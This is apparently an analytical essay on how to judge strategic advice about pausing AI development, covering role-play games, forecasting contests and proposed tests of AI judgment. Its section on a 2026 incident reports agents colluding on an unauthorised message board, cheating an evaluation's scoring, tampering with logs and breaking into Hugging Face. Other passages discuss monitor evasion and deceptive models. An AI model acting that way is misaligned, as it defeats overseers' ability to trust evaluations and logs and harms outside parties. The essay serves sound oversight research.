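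An exercise about the six-month pause might have one team play the laboratory that pauses and another play its closest rival. The organisers could run it with 20 separate pairs of teams and count how many rivals sped up, slowed down or offered a deal. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* reports that role-playing predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes, and a pause by one of two leading laboratories would be such a case.

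Green's players had advantages that players in an AI exercise would lack. Each dispute had a handful of parties, a single decision to make and a short list of possible results, written by somebody who knew how the dispute had ended. An AI race lasts for years, involves thousands of people and may end in a way that nobody listed. Students can imagine being an angry nurse or a worried finance director fairly well, but it is much less clear that anyone can play a superintelligence. I would trust a role-play to predict how a rival's managers react in the first week of a pause, but hardly at all to predict how the race ends. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, however many groups acted them out.

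### Forty-three games about AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about AI strategy from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its stated purpose is to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions and get a stronger sense of what the gradual development of AI might mean. It has several versions, including an online game and a tabletop one.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reported on a role-play game tested at over 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. Its preliminary findings suggested that role-play is a promising way to explore possible futures and to train people to think about strategic mistakes they can still avoid. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four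 years. Recurring patterns included the destabilising effects of races, the importance of international cooperation in avoiding catastrophe, and the difficulty of reconciling the interests of companies and states.

These are claims about what happened in the games and what players may learn from them. A player who believes a six-month lead is decisive, and then sees another team catch up by stealing a model, has found a flaw in a plan. But this doesn't show how often real companies would lose a lead that way, and Green's 62% doesn't automatically apply to a game about a situation whose outcome is still unknown.

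Playing more games would not fix this. If 34 of the 43 games had ended in a dangerous race (an invented figure), the rate would be 79%, with the usual margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. That margin applies only to how often *this game* ends in a race when people like these play it. If the rules make cooperation harder than it really is, all 43 games share the error, just as two panels of forecasters can agree closely and share the same error. Some of the game's designers also wrote up the patterns, so they may have seen what they had built the game to show.

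The organisers could use Green's method to test how accurately the game predicts events. Before a summit or a vote on an AI bill, they could have twenty groups act out the negotiations, record what each group decided, and compare those decisions with the actual outcome a few months later. A good record on ten such events would be decent evidence that the game captures how governments bargain over AI, but it wouldn't show how they would bargain during an emergency.

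### Worlds that can run twice

A role-play can't show what the same people would have done if one thing had been different, and the causal part of a strategic judgment depends on that comparison. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FOCUS on this problem. Intelligence analysts constantly make claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and then draw lessons from them. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* said that hardly any research had measured how accurate such claims are, so there was little reason to think the lessons were usually right.

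The organisers turned to simulations. One was *Civilization V*, a computer game in which players build and fight over empires. The computer played all the sides. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the procedure for one game:

1. The computer played a game of 500 turns, in which the Inca became by far the strongest power.
2. Forecasters received a report on that game, 57 pages long.
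3. They had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start.
4. The researchers ran the game again and again with the river dry, and compared the forecasts with the results.

Rerunning the game also gets rid of most of the luck in the score. Suppose the Inca win 55% of the games without the river. One forecaster had said 60% and another 75%. If the researchers ran the dry-river game only once, the first forecaster's expected Brier score would be

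(0.60 − 0.55)² + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.0025 + 0.2475 = 0.25,

and the second's would be 0.04 + 0.2475, or about 0.29. Nearly all of both scores comes from the last term, which is chance and has nothing to do with skill. With a thousand runs, the researchers can compare each forecast with the frequency itself, so the errors are 0.0025 and 0.04, and the better forecaster is obvious after one question.

Four teams competed in the first round. Students of intelligence analysis served as the control group. Good Judgment, which Philip Tetlock helped to lead, entered 30 superforecasters, who answered about 100 questions on four simulations, including a fictional epidemic. The superforecasters came first, scoring 0.6 standard deviations above the students. A team from Raytheon BBN, a research company, scored 0.37 standard deviations above the students. It had recruited members of the public, screened them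 with intelligence and personality tests, and taught them to alternate between working alone and together. The fourth team did about as well as the students.

In the simulated epidemic, the forecasters saw data for one county and had to predict what closing schools early would have done across a whole island. Tetlock and a colleague, Barbara Mellers, put the same question to epidemiologists who had been advising the superforecasters. Mellers said the epidemiologists' answers were "way off", possibly because they relied on knowledge of real epidemics that didn't apply to the invented one.

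Nobody had published research on these results when Quartz described them, and the programme's published evidence on the point is thin. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a conference poster from the Raytheon side, studied how best to combine the judgments of three-person teams. Including each member's earlier forecasts as well as their final ones improved the combined forecasts. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about the factual outcome made them worse. Both differences were tiny and may be noise. If the second is real, it counts against choosing advisers on "what if" questions by their record on what did happen.

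Some general habits may carry over from such a world to AI strategy. The superforecasters first considered how often things happened in general, then looked at the particular case. One of them, Ezra Karger, used 50 practice games with six players each, which gave him 300 examples to start from, but an adviser on a pause has no practice games. Don Moore, a psychologist who did not take part in FOCUS, was also sceptical, because his research suggests that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may stay overconfident in another.

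Karger later helped build a similar test for AI systems, which gives a rough measure of how well forecasting skill in a game carries over to real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. An AI model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts events up to turn 270. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the game and scores on real-world questions was 0.43. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the model that does better in the game is also the better of the two on real events in about 65% of pairs. This is better than chance, but an official would want a stronger correlation before relying on game scores.

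Lee and colleagues also changed the game world and scored forecasts of what followed. They copied a saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 pieces of gold, and played on. All nine models tested this way forecast slightly better when they knew about the change. Lee and colleagues describe this part as a demonstration and warn that the game has fixed rules and rule-based opponents, so skill at it may not transfer to a world with opponents who adapt. Real strategists face such opponents, some of whom read the strategists' reports.

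A simulation built to model an AI race would have the same fault as the role-playing game, even if it looked more relevant, because its results would follow from whatever its designers believed about races. Familiar labels can make things worse. The American defence research agency DARPA had teams of social scientists study four simulated societies, work out what caused what, and prescribe policies. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), one of those teams, reported in *Does big data serve policy?* that the names of the variables misled them into making real-world assumptions that didn't hold in the simulated world. Somebody who studied a simulated "arms race" could easily make the opposite mistake and take a fact about the program for a fact about arms races.

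For the real world, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, settled for what they called a silver standard. They estimated what four American schools of thought believed about China, and how those beliefs would change if history had gone differently. In the school most worried about China, the estimated chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years fell only from 39% to 32% if Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to build up its defences, even though that school favours this policy most. The figures were the three researchers' own readings of the experts, and nobody can say whether 32% is right. But the method can reveal that a policy matters less to its supporters' forecasts than their enthusiasm suggests. Someone who advises a pause could make similar estimates using AI companies' past decisions in an afternoon.

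### Will a serious warning bring regulation?

Real events sometimes provide tests that no researcher would dare to arrange. People who would let AI development continue at full speed often rely on the claim that a serious warning will bring regulation, so society can wait for one. This claim is about politics rather than superintelligence, so it should be testable on smaller warnings.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and within four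 hours they had a way of cheating on any task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early explanation, that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. A month later, the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation calculated its scores. The two explanations suggest different remedies, so an incident is not much use as feedback until somebody with access has investigated it. METR was asking for roughly this when it called on companies to log such events systematically and let outsiders examine the worst.

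OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI:

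- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

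All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of them is law.

If the claim was that a serious warning would bring lawsuits and strong proposals, it has done well. If it was that Congress would act within months, it has failed. Most people who make the claim never say which they mean, and the figures below show how much depends on it. Suppose a believer gives a 60% chance that a federal law follows within two years of the warning, but only 5% within five months, because Congress is slow. A doubter gives 10% and 1%. The absence of a law by December favours the doubter by

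0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04,

which is almost nothing. If there is still no law in July 2028, the ratio will be 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25. A believer who had expected a 50% chance of a law within five months would already be behind by about 2 to 1.

It is also hard to tell what the break-in caused. Trahan's bill revises an earlier version, and Congress might have taken up AI this year anyway. The best sign of influence is the SAFE AI Act's provision on liability for unintended actions against third parties, which is almost exactly what Hugging Face would have wanted. A fair test would involve checking when work began on each bill and what its sponsors were proposing in June.

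Defenders of the claim may reply that the break-in wasn't serious enough, and that a disaster with many deaths would bring a law within weeks. They may well be right, but if they can say this after every incident, the claim can't be refuted. The same was true of the officers' belief that the Soviets were hiding missiles in monasteries. Advisers could avoid this problem by writing down now what would count as serious (for example, a certain number of deaths or a week without control of a model), what law they would expect, and by when.

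Timing is the weakest point when the claim has to support a strategy. Racing now because a warning will let us stop later works only if the law takes effect before the decisive outcome. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down. On that forecast, even a strong law passed unusually quickly after a warning in 2026 would take effect too late. On Ege Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation, there would be plenty of time. So I think the events since July modestly support the claim that warnings move politicians, but do little to support the strategy that depends on it.

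### A model that stayed on the shelf

Companies' safety rules also serve as trials, because they can test critics' claim that a company will drop voluntary standards as soon as it stands to lose something by keeping them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

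A leading company has held back a finished model on safety grounds, which disproves the prediction that none ever would. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. How much this decision shows about future ones depends on how much the company gave up. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers probably waited only a month or so longer for something new. A laboratory that paused for six months while a rival caught up would give up far more, and might not keep to the same standard.

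OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that deceives them or strays from the task. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that failed only on something safety researchers worried about. If a company held back such a model while a competitor released an equivalent, that would be much better evidence that the standard itself affects release decisions.

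The standard also governed a release, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones running inside OpenAI's own evaluation, so a rule about what the public may use would not have stopped them. Approval before release, as in Schiff's bill, would leave the same gap unless the evaluations began earlier. An adviser whose plan relies on company standards should check which stage each standard covers, because in many of the scenarios that worry people most, including *AI 2027*, the dangerous system is doing research inside the company long before any customer sees it.

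Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done after release. The case can therefore be evidence that OpenAI will apply its standard, but it can't show that the standard is set at the right level.

### Low risk, for the wrong reason

Sometimes a trial goes well and an outsider can explain why. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR tentatively agreed in its October 2026 review.

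Anthropic's strategy relies on alignment training and safeguards to keep increasingly capable models safe. METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or the training, so the low risk is limited evidence that the strategy works. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

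A small calculation shows why a good result can mean so little here. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone does. If they are strong enough, a sound strategy fails 2% of the time and a poor one 30%. The chance of getting through safely is then

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.996 with the sound strategy, and

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94 with the poor one.

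A safe outcome has a probability of 0.996 under the sound strategy and 0.94 under an unsound one, a ratio of about 1.06 to 1. Once every model is strong enough to do real damage, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.70, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. A safe outcome therefore becomes better evidence for the sound strategy only as the trial becomes more dangerous, and it is still fairly weak evidence then.

This applies to many optimistic claims about AI safety, including some from people who want to slow down. If a company pauses for six months and nothing goes wrong, the models may have been too weak to cause trouble even without the pause. The review doesn't show that Anthropic's strategy is bad either, since a strategy that has not yet faced difficult conditions could turn out to be excellent.

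A better trial would deliberately strain the safeguards while the models are still weak. Evaluators could insert 200 examples of bad behaviour into a company's internal traffic, without telling the monitoring team, and count how many the team catches. Catching 190 would make effective monitoring a plausible explanation for a year without incidents, alongside the models' limited capability. If the team caught only 90, the company would learn about the gaps before models were capable enough to exploit them. The examples would have to be hard to detect and become harder over time, because a capable model trying to evade the monitors would choose the kinds of behaviour they miss.

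## What AI systems' measured performance says about their strategic advice

Company leaders and officials can ask an AI system whether to pause AI development. The system can answer hundreds of test questions in a few months, so it can build a track record much faster than a human adviser.

The value of that record depends on which ability it measures. An AI system can be good at predicting events, such as whether a rival will release a comparable model within six months. It can be good at ranking options as experts would, which would give a laboratory roughly the advice it could get from a panel of AI strategists. Or it can be good at recommending options that lead to better results than the alternatives. A laboratory deciding whether to pause needs this third ability, but most of the solid evidence is about predicting events.

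### A tie with the professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Forecasters get new topical questions every week (Metaculus, 2026), and the current season lasts from late August to 1 January. AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

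In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between bots and professional forecasters. In its spring 2026 season, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions and gave 99 of them to ten professionals chosen for their records on the site. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots it picked. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no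 questions.

The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots gave an event 50%, the professionals gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots score about −18. The table shows the average for each season. The last column converts it into a ratio, as if every question had been yes-or-no.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual result, as a share of the professionals' |
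| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots may be slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals.

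The best individual forecasters in the summer were still human, with four of the ten professionals ranking above every bot. But professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bots varied a lot, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so anyone who wants forecasts as good as the professionals' has to pick bots with good records.

Other evidence suggests the same, with more caveats. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

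Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company, whose business depends on human superforecasters, reports that AI models have not matched them in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites professional forecasters' large lead over AI at Metaculus, but that lead had shrunk to about one point by the spring.

### Questions that end within months

All of Metaculus's spring questions resolved by May 2026. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for an IPO by mid-March.

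*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a good set of test questions has to leave out. Around 1 October 2025, the researchers had AI agents write questions based on news articles and company forecasts, all due to resolve by the end of the year. They kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. Each question needed the top rating for clarity, and a checking agent had to be very certain that another agent could look up the answer. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better). Always forecasting 29%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored about 0.21.

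These filters are sensible, but they would exclude many of the questions a strategist wants answered. For example, "Will six months of extra work make the AIs safer to hand over to?" has no agreed answer to look up, and nobody could resolve it by December.

Short-term questions can also reward habits that would harm strategic advice. The standard prompt Metaculus gives its own bots tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This approach worked well enough in a season when two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A bot with this habit could do well for years and still underestimate the chance of a sudden change.

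These systems can't have a long-range forecasting record yet. They first matched the professional forecasters in 2026, so a five-year forecast made at that level can't be scored until 2031. By then, developers will have replaced the system that made it several times. Metaculus's best in-house bot in the spring ran on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. With a human adviser, an official can at least learn something about the same person from an old forecast. But people's short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their long-term views on risk, and nobody knows whether the same is true of AI systems.

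Conditional questions are the other big gap, because advice about a pause depends on what would happen with and without one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. Its example is how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nine models forecast a computer game slightly better when they knew about a change to it, which is mildly encouraging.

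Contest organisers could start collecting better evidence now. If they asked 200 questions such as "if this court rules against the company, will it close the plant by June?", and half the conditions came true, they could score 100 forecasts within months. The scores would show whether AI systems understand what one event implies about another, but not whether they can separate the effects of a decision from the effects of whatever led to it.

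### Agreeing with investors

In research on business strategy, AI systems compare plans, which is closer to the advice a laboratory wants. Many of these studies have no record of how the plans turned out, so they compare the systems' opinions with experts' opinions.

The first results come from *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), which reports two studies with GPT-3.5, a model that was already dated at the time. One study used ten business plans from a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and mentoring. GPT-3.5 received each entrepreneur's description of a problem and wrote the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment experience rated ten plans each, without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated the AI's versions 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' originals.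 All of that advantage came from plans the accelerator had rejected, and the AI's versions did about as well as the plans it had accepted.

GPT-3.5 could write plans that appealed to investors. None of its plans became a company, so nobody knows whether following them would have worked.

In the other study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a start-up competition, using the same criteria as the judges. Its scores correlated with the judges' average at 0.52. On a standard measure of agreement, it scored 0.51 against the judges' average, while individual judges scored only 0.25 against one another. So its scores tracked the little that the judges' scores had in common.

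*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI rankings with experts' rankings, using two sets of 60 business models. AI systems from five developers compared the business models in pairs. These AI systems are now old, and some of their faults were basic. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options, GPT-4 Turbo made the same choice 80.9% of the time, the highest rate, and GPT-3.5 did so 29.9% of the time, the lowest, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*. Random choice would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 was mostly choosing by position.

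Combining many answers from different models, prompts and assigned roles removed much of this noise. The combined rankings correlated with the experts' rankings at about 0.67 in both studies. The top-ranked option matched the experts' in five of ten industries in one study and four of ten in the other. These results measure only agreement with the experts.

Agreement with experts is weak evidence of good judgment unless the experts are themselves accurate. Suppose an AI's scores have a correlation of *a* with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores have a correlation of *b* with actual success. The AI's own correlation with success can then be anything between

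*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* is 0.52 and *b* is 0.2, the range is −0.73 to 0.94, so the AI could be far better than the experts or much worse than guessing. Even if *a* were 0.9, the range would be −0.25 to 0.61.

### Thirty ventures with real results

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested predictions against actual outcomes. They asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The projects were still raising money, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers published the predictions before the results were known.

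The models, managers and investors all worked from the same anonymous project summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, which made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Together, 346 managers covered the same comparisons. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without any technology.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
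| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The top model's lead probably overstates its ability slightly, because it was the best of 19 models and there were only 30 projects. Its advantage over the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But several versions of GPT-5 also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so one lucky model doesn't explain the result. The top scorers date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI group despite high scores on most common benchmarks, which suggests that general ability is an imperfect guide to this skill.

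The experts' rankings correlated with those of the top models at only about 0.2 to 0.58. A researcher who graded the models by their agreement with experts, without knowing the results, would have rated the best forecasters as mediocre.

This study measures how well an AI predicts the amount of money projects will raise. An investor could fairly easily use these predictions to choose well by backing the projects the AI ranks highest, as long as a single investment does little to change how much a project raises. A laboratory can't use predictions this way to decide whether to pause, because pausing changes what its rivals do. Money raised is also a narrow measure of success, since backers can pay for a product that never works.

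### The same answer for every company

A good adviser has to notice when the facts call for a different answer. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested whether AI models do this. They gave seven models seven business dilemmas, such as whether to compete on distinctive products or on low cost, and ran each one 50 times. Almost every model favoured distinctive products, long-term thinking, and using AI to help workers rather than replace them.

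The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5 with different prompts, and more than 15,000 others with different descriptions of the company, such as a technology start-up, a bank or a non-profit. Adding context moved the share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. Better prompts changed the answers on product strategy and on replacing workers by less than 2%. On the other five dilemmas, most of the effect came from swapping the order of the options. When GPT-5 was allowed to recommend a mixture, it often recommended both options.

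The study did not measure outcomes, so it can't show how many of these answers were wrong. Perhaps most companies should compete on distinctive products. If that is right for 70% of them, a model that always recommends it will be right 70% of the time, but a company gains nothing by asking because it already knows what the answer will be. Romasanta and colleagues think the models absorbed the preference from business writing online, where low-cost strategies get less attention than they deserve. That explanation is plausible, though the study did not test it. The models are also old, so someone should repeat the study on current ones.

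Advice on AI also has fashionable answers, such as international cooperation, more safety research and a "balanced" pace of development, which sound reasonable in almost any situation. A laboratory whose nearest rival is two years behind should probably get different advice from one whose rival is two weeks behind. If an AI system recommends a short pause to both, its recommendation is weak evidence of what either should do.

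The closest thing to a direct test of whether models choose well uses simulated companies. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, describes a benchmark by Allen and McDonald in which models make a series of irreversible decisions with delayed or noisy feedback. The models have improved impressively overall, but the most advanced ones have become worse at managing uncertainty. This is worrying because most of the difficulty in strategy comes from uncertainty. The simulation also leaves out real competition between several players, politics, and ethics, all of which matter in a decision about a pause.

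The same essay describes a comparison of how well people and eight models found analogies for business problems. The models rarely missed a good analogy but often added ones that did not fit, while people often missed good analogies but rarely used bad ones. An official could therefore use an AI system to make a long list of historical cases, then have people who know the cases remove those that do not fit.

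People who receive better forecasts don't necessarily become better forecasters. In another experiment the essay covers, access to an AI model led people to consider more factors in less depth and did not improve their predictions. In the Kickstarter study, combining human and AI rankings did no better than the best model alone. A laboratory that keeps a human in charge of the decision may therefore benefit less from its AI adviser than it would expect from the adviser's scores.

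### How far to trust advice about a pause

*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that organisations will give AI systems more freedom where they can score decisions repeatedly, limit the damage from mistakes, state the goal clearly, and hold someone responsible. Forecasting a rival's next release meets all four conditions, but deciding whether to pause AI development meets perhaps only the last. Nobody can score that decision repeatedly, a mistake may be permanent, and people disagree about how bad it would be for a reckless rival to win.

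The 2026 contest results are a good reason to ask AI systems for the forecasts that strategic advice contains. Alexander points out that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An official can now get forecasts of similar quality on a hundred questions about ratification, inspections and rivals' releases, and check those that resolve early before relying on the rest. The danger is that the official will then ask the same system whether to sign the treaty, and trust its answer as much as its forecasts.

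Agreement with experts is even less useful for judging strategic advice about AI than it was for judging business plans. In the 2023 search for cruxes, the sceptics' final median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. An AI system that answered 10%, roughly the average of the two, would match neither group. If it closely matched one group, an official would learn whose views it had picked up, but not whether those views were right.

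Asking several AI systems may not add much either. In the Kickstarter study, most GPT-5 versions produced rankings that correlated at 0.80 or more with one another. Models from different developers also gave much the same fashionable business advice. Such systems may agree only because they learned from the same writing.

An AI system's developer may also have a stake in the strategic advice the system gives. A company that makes money from AI could lose a lot if governments slowed AI development, and those governments might consult a model it trained. The company could slant the model unintentionally, since its staff decide which answers count as reasonable during training. Forecasting contests probably wouldn't reveal this slant, because most of their questions are about things like petrol prices, where the developer has little to gain.

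Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an official thinks that pausing and carrying on are equally likely to be the better option, and that an unbiased AI adviser would pick the better one 80% of the time. The official also sees a 30% chance that training has slanted the adviser so that it always recommends carrying on. If it recommends carrying on, the odds that this is right are

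(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.86 / 0.44,

or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 66%. If it recommends a pause, the odds are 0.56 / 0.14, or 4 to 1, which is 80%. Advice that goes against the slant keeps its full weight, because a slanted adviser would never have given it.

The direction of the slant isn't always obvious. A leading company might gain from a pause that kept its rivals behind. A developer might have trained its model to be modest about what AIs can do, which would then lead the model to advise against handing research over to AIs whatever the facts were. An official could test for a slant by describing a dozen invented laboratories to the model, some with strong reasons to pause and some with strong reasons to carry on, and seeing whether its recommendation changes.

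## Testing an AI adviser on questions nobody can check

An official can catch a crude slant in an AI system by describing invented laboratories to it. Testing its advice about a real pause is much harder, because nobody can check the answer in time. In February 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described what AI systems would need before people could defer to them on such decisions, and how developers might test whether the systems have it.

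### What deference on strategy would require

The AIs must not be scheming, and they need good judgment on questions where feedback is poor or missing. They must apply that judgment just as faithfully when nobody can check their work. After a handover, they would decide when to build their successors and how to divide their effort between making AI safer, making it more capable and dealing with outside threats such as rival projects. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, which might amount to a decade or two of human time. Throughout, they must not drift from their instructions or talk one another into delusions.

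Greenblatt doesn't think the first such AIs have to be perfect, because part of their job is to make the next ones more trustworthy. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first generation has 16 serious faults. After four rounds, one fault is left if each new generation has half as many as the last, but there are about 39 if each has a quarter more. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how it works or how hard it is to reach.

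His tests depend on the large assumption that developers have already dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently because they notice they are being tested.

### Tests for work that nobody can mark

The most thorough tests would use a field that people understand better than AI strategy. One of Greenblatt's examples is string theory, which physicists have studied extensively. Developers could give an AI what was known in the field's early days, let it work alone, and ask physicists whether it went in sensible directions. The AI must not have read the later papers, so developers would have to filter its training data or train a new model on older text.

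Testing an AI on unpublished research avoids that problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study dangers from advanced AI, have kept some of their conceptual work private. Evaluators could check whether an AI reaches the same findings or improves on them. A match would be impressive, but it would show that the AI reasons like the researchers at these organizations, who may be wrong.

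Developers can also observe the AI in a trial period of work. Suppose the AIs will work on their own for five months after the handover. A one-month trial at 50 times human speed would give each copy the equivalent of more than four years of work, and the real job would be only five times as long. Greenblatt doesn't think length is the main difficulty. In some fields, checking work takes about as long as doing it, so people might need years to review what the AIs did in that month. The trial would also have to leave out the most dangerous steps, such as training a more powerful AI, and strategic advice is mostly about those steps.

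Forecasting requires some of the same abilities as strategy, and forecasts can be scored. In Greenblatt's version of the test, developers leave forecasting out of the AI's training, then give it huge resources and ask it to forecast as well as it can. A good AI would work out how to train a copy of itself for the job, allow for differences between its practice questions and the real ones, and combine several methods sensibly. If developers had trained it on forecasting directly, a good score might reflect a habit that doesn't help with other tasks. The bots that have caught up with professional forecasters were built to forecast, so their scores are weaker evidence of strategic ability than they appear.

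### Turning down the supervision

None of these tests covers the tasks that matter most, so someone has to judge whether good behaviour extends to those tasks. Greenblatt suggests measuring how much an AI's behaviour depends on the quality of supervision during training. Developers would train several copies of a model, deliberately supervising some less well than they could, and then examine all of them much more carefully.

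The table shows invented results for two training methods. Each figure is the share of strategy memos that an expert panel judged sound after spending 200 hours on each memo.

| Reviewers' time per memo during training | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 80% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 82% | 60% |
| 16 hours | 81% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 82% | 80% |

The two methods score about the same in the last row, but method B depends much more on review. With method B, every fourfold increase in reviewers' time adds ten points, so the AI seems to have learned to satisfy whoever was checking. On a question that would take 12,800 hours to check properly, 64 hours of review is as small a share of the time needed as one hour was here, and the AI's advice might be sound only half the time. With method A, the amount of review hardly affects the score, which is some reason to expect sound advice on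 harder questions too.

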